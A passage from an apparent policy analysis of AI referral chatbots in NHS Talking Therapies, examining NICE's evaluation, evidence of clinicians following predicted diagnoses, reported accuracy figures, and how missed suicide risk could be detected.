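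If the chatbot's information had affected how often treatment changed, for either reason, the rate of change should have differed between patients who gave full answers and those who did not. The rates did not differ significantly, but the test was very weak because few changes were expected. Of the 153 patients without full answers, about nine would have changed treatment at the chatbot users' average rate and about 16 at the other patients' rate.

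Better data could show whether the chatbot improves clinicians' first decisions or clinicians merely follow it. A specialist who had not seen the chatbot's report could interview a random sample of patients and decide what each patient's problem was. Clinicians who had the report should agree with the specialist more often than clinicians without it if the chatbot improves their decisions. If they merely follow the chatbot, they should agree with it more often, including when the specialist thinks it is wrong. Clinical experts advising NICE recommended a similar check, comparing clinicians' labels with a "gold standard" assessment. Services could also hide the predicted problem from clinicians for a random half of patients while still showing the questionnaire scores.

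### Do clinicians follow the predicted problem?

Limbic has tested whether the newer version sways clinicians. Forty clinicians read 40 example referrals, with and without the extra questionnaire chosen by the model. The choice was right in 20 cases and wrong in the other 20. Limbic concluded that the model's suggestions did not appear to bias clinicians.

NICE's summary makes that hard to accept without more detail. The suggestion made a statistically significant difference to how accurately clinicians named the main problem, even in the 20 cases where it was wrong. If accuracy fell in those cases, the suggestion biased clinicians. If it rose, a low score on the wrong questionnaire may have helped them rule out the suggested problem. Either way, the clinicians could not talk to these patients, and talking to patients is their main chance to correct an error.

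Limbic says the model is about 93% accurate, but it counts a prediction as right if either of the model's top two choices matches the patient's diagnosis. The figure would also be too high if the clinician who made the diagnosis had already read the prediction.

The same difficulty affects a randomised trial of about 5,000 patients that compares the new version with the old one. In early results, clinicians using the new version identified more specific anxiety disorders. They may have found disorders they would otherwise have missed, or recorded what the chatbot suggested. The trial needs an independent diagnosis to show which.

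Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 clinicians, nine in ten of whom had been in post for less than five years. The clinicians felt more confident and found assessments less mentally demanding when they had the chatbot's report. They also rated tasks as easier, especially preparing for the assessment and finishing it on time. This benefits staff in a stressful job. But the survey did not measure whether assessments were accurate, and a clinician who had stopped questioning the report would probably also feel more confident and find the work easier.

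In July 2025 NICE allowed services to use Limbic Access and Wysa's referral chatbot for three years while the companies collect more evidence. It made no recommendation on a third product, AskFirst, because it had no evidence to consider. NICE called the risk low, partly because patients can refer themselves in other ways and partly because the chatbots do not make clinical judgements independently of a clinician. The second reason depends on clinicians forming their own judgements, and NICE's experts worried that the software might present information selectively and lead clinicians to a wrong diagnosis. NICE also excluded the software's predictions of a patient's problem from its evaluation, so its risk assessment does not cover the feature most likely to influence clinicians. Services already use the version with this feature.

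Wysa also makes a chatbot that offers support to patients waiting for therapy. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, a randomised trial with 76 patients, depression scores changed by almost the same amount with and without the chatbot. The trial did not test the referral chatbot.

### Who sees a warning about suicide

If a patient reports an acute risk, such as an intention to die by suicide, Limbic Access immediately directs them to emergency services and sends the Talking Therapies service a "crisis alert". Mircea and colleagues do not say who receives the alert or how quickly anyone must respond. Wysa's chatbot flags patients using criteria that each service sets, and a clinician reviews the flagged patients.

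NICE's papers describe three ways that services handle less obvious risks. In some services, a clinician reads every referral. In others, an administrator reads it first and passes on anything worrying. The rest assess risk only at the first appointment. Chatbot users at Everyturn waited an average of 15 days for that appointment, so a patient whose risk the chatbot had missed could wait that long before a clinician asked about it. Risk can also change during the wait, and clinicians should repeat the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 if the answers are more than two weeks old.

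Wysa says that more than a third of patients complete its questions between 6pm and 9am, when a talking therapy service may have nobody on duty. An alert sent at 2am may therefore go unread until morning, and the patient's safety then depends on whether they ring the emergency number on the screen. Even staff who are on duty may fail to reach a patient, as happened with Hollie Loraine after a clinician upgraded her NHS 111 call within minutes.

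Missed risks are also hard to see in the figures the companies collect. Of 17,931 patients who rated Limbic Access, 0.8%, or about 140 people, found it unhelpful and said they needed immediate human attention. The figure does not show how many of them were in danger or whether the chatbot had raised an alert. One expert NICE consulted was concerned about how the AI handles "risky utterances". Yet NICE asked the companies to collect evidence on the quality of information, clinical decisions, time, cost and patients' opinions, but not a separate count of missed suicide risk.

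### Why hospital records reveal less than they do for physical illness

For a stroke or a blocked bowel, a hospital admission within a day is a reasonable, if imperfect, sign that the patient was already seriously ill at triage, but suicidal intent can develop or disappear between the chat and the event. Suppose a chatbot flagged 60 of 100 patients who went to hospital after harming themselves within three months of using it. Hospital records cannot show whether each of the other 40 hid their thoughts from the chatbot, answered truthfully and was misjudged, or became suicidal weeks later after losing a job.

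Judging triage by hospital records can make good triage look bad. If a flag leads to a telephone call that keeps a patient safe, the patient may never go to hospital, and the flag will look like a false alarm. The records also miss some people who harm themselves, because they never seek treatment. Most mistakes in this kind of triage cause harm that no hospital would record, such as months of the wrong therapy or a patient who gives up and leaves.

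In Talking Therapies, a clinician should assess every patient the service accepts, whatever the chatbot's result. NHS 111 lacks this check for most callers it sends home. Services could use the assessments to count the patients whom the chatbot rated as low risk but the clinician found to be at high risk. For a random sample, the clinician should assess risk before seeing the chatbot's rating, since "low risk" at the top of a report could discourage further questions. Someone would also have to contact the patients who dropped out before the assessment, because the count would otherwise miss them.
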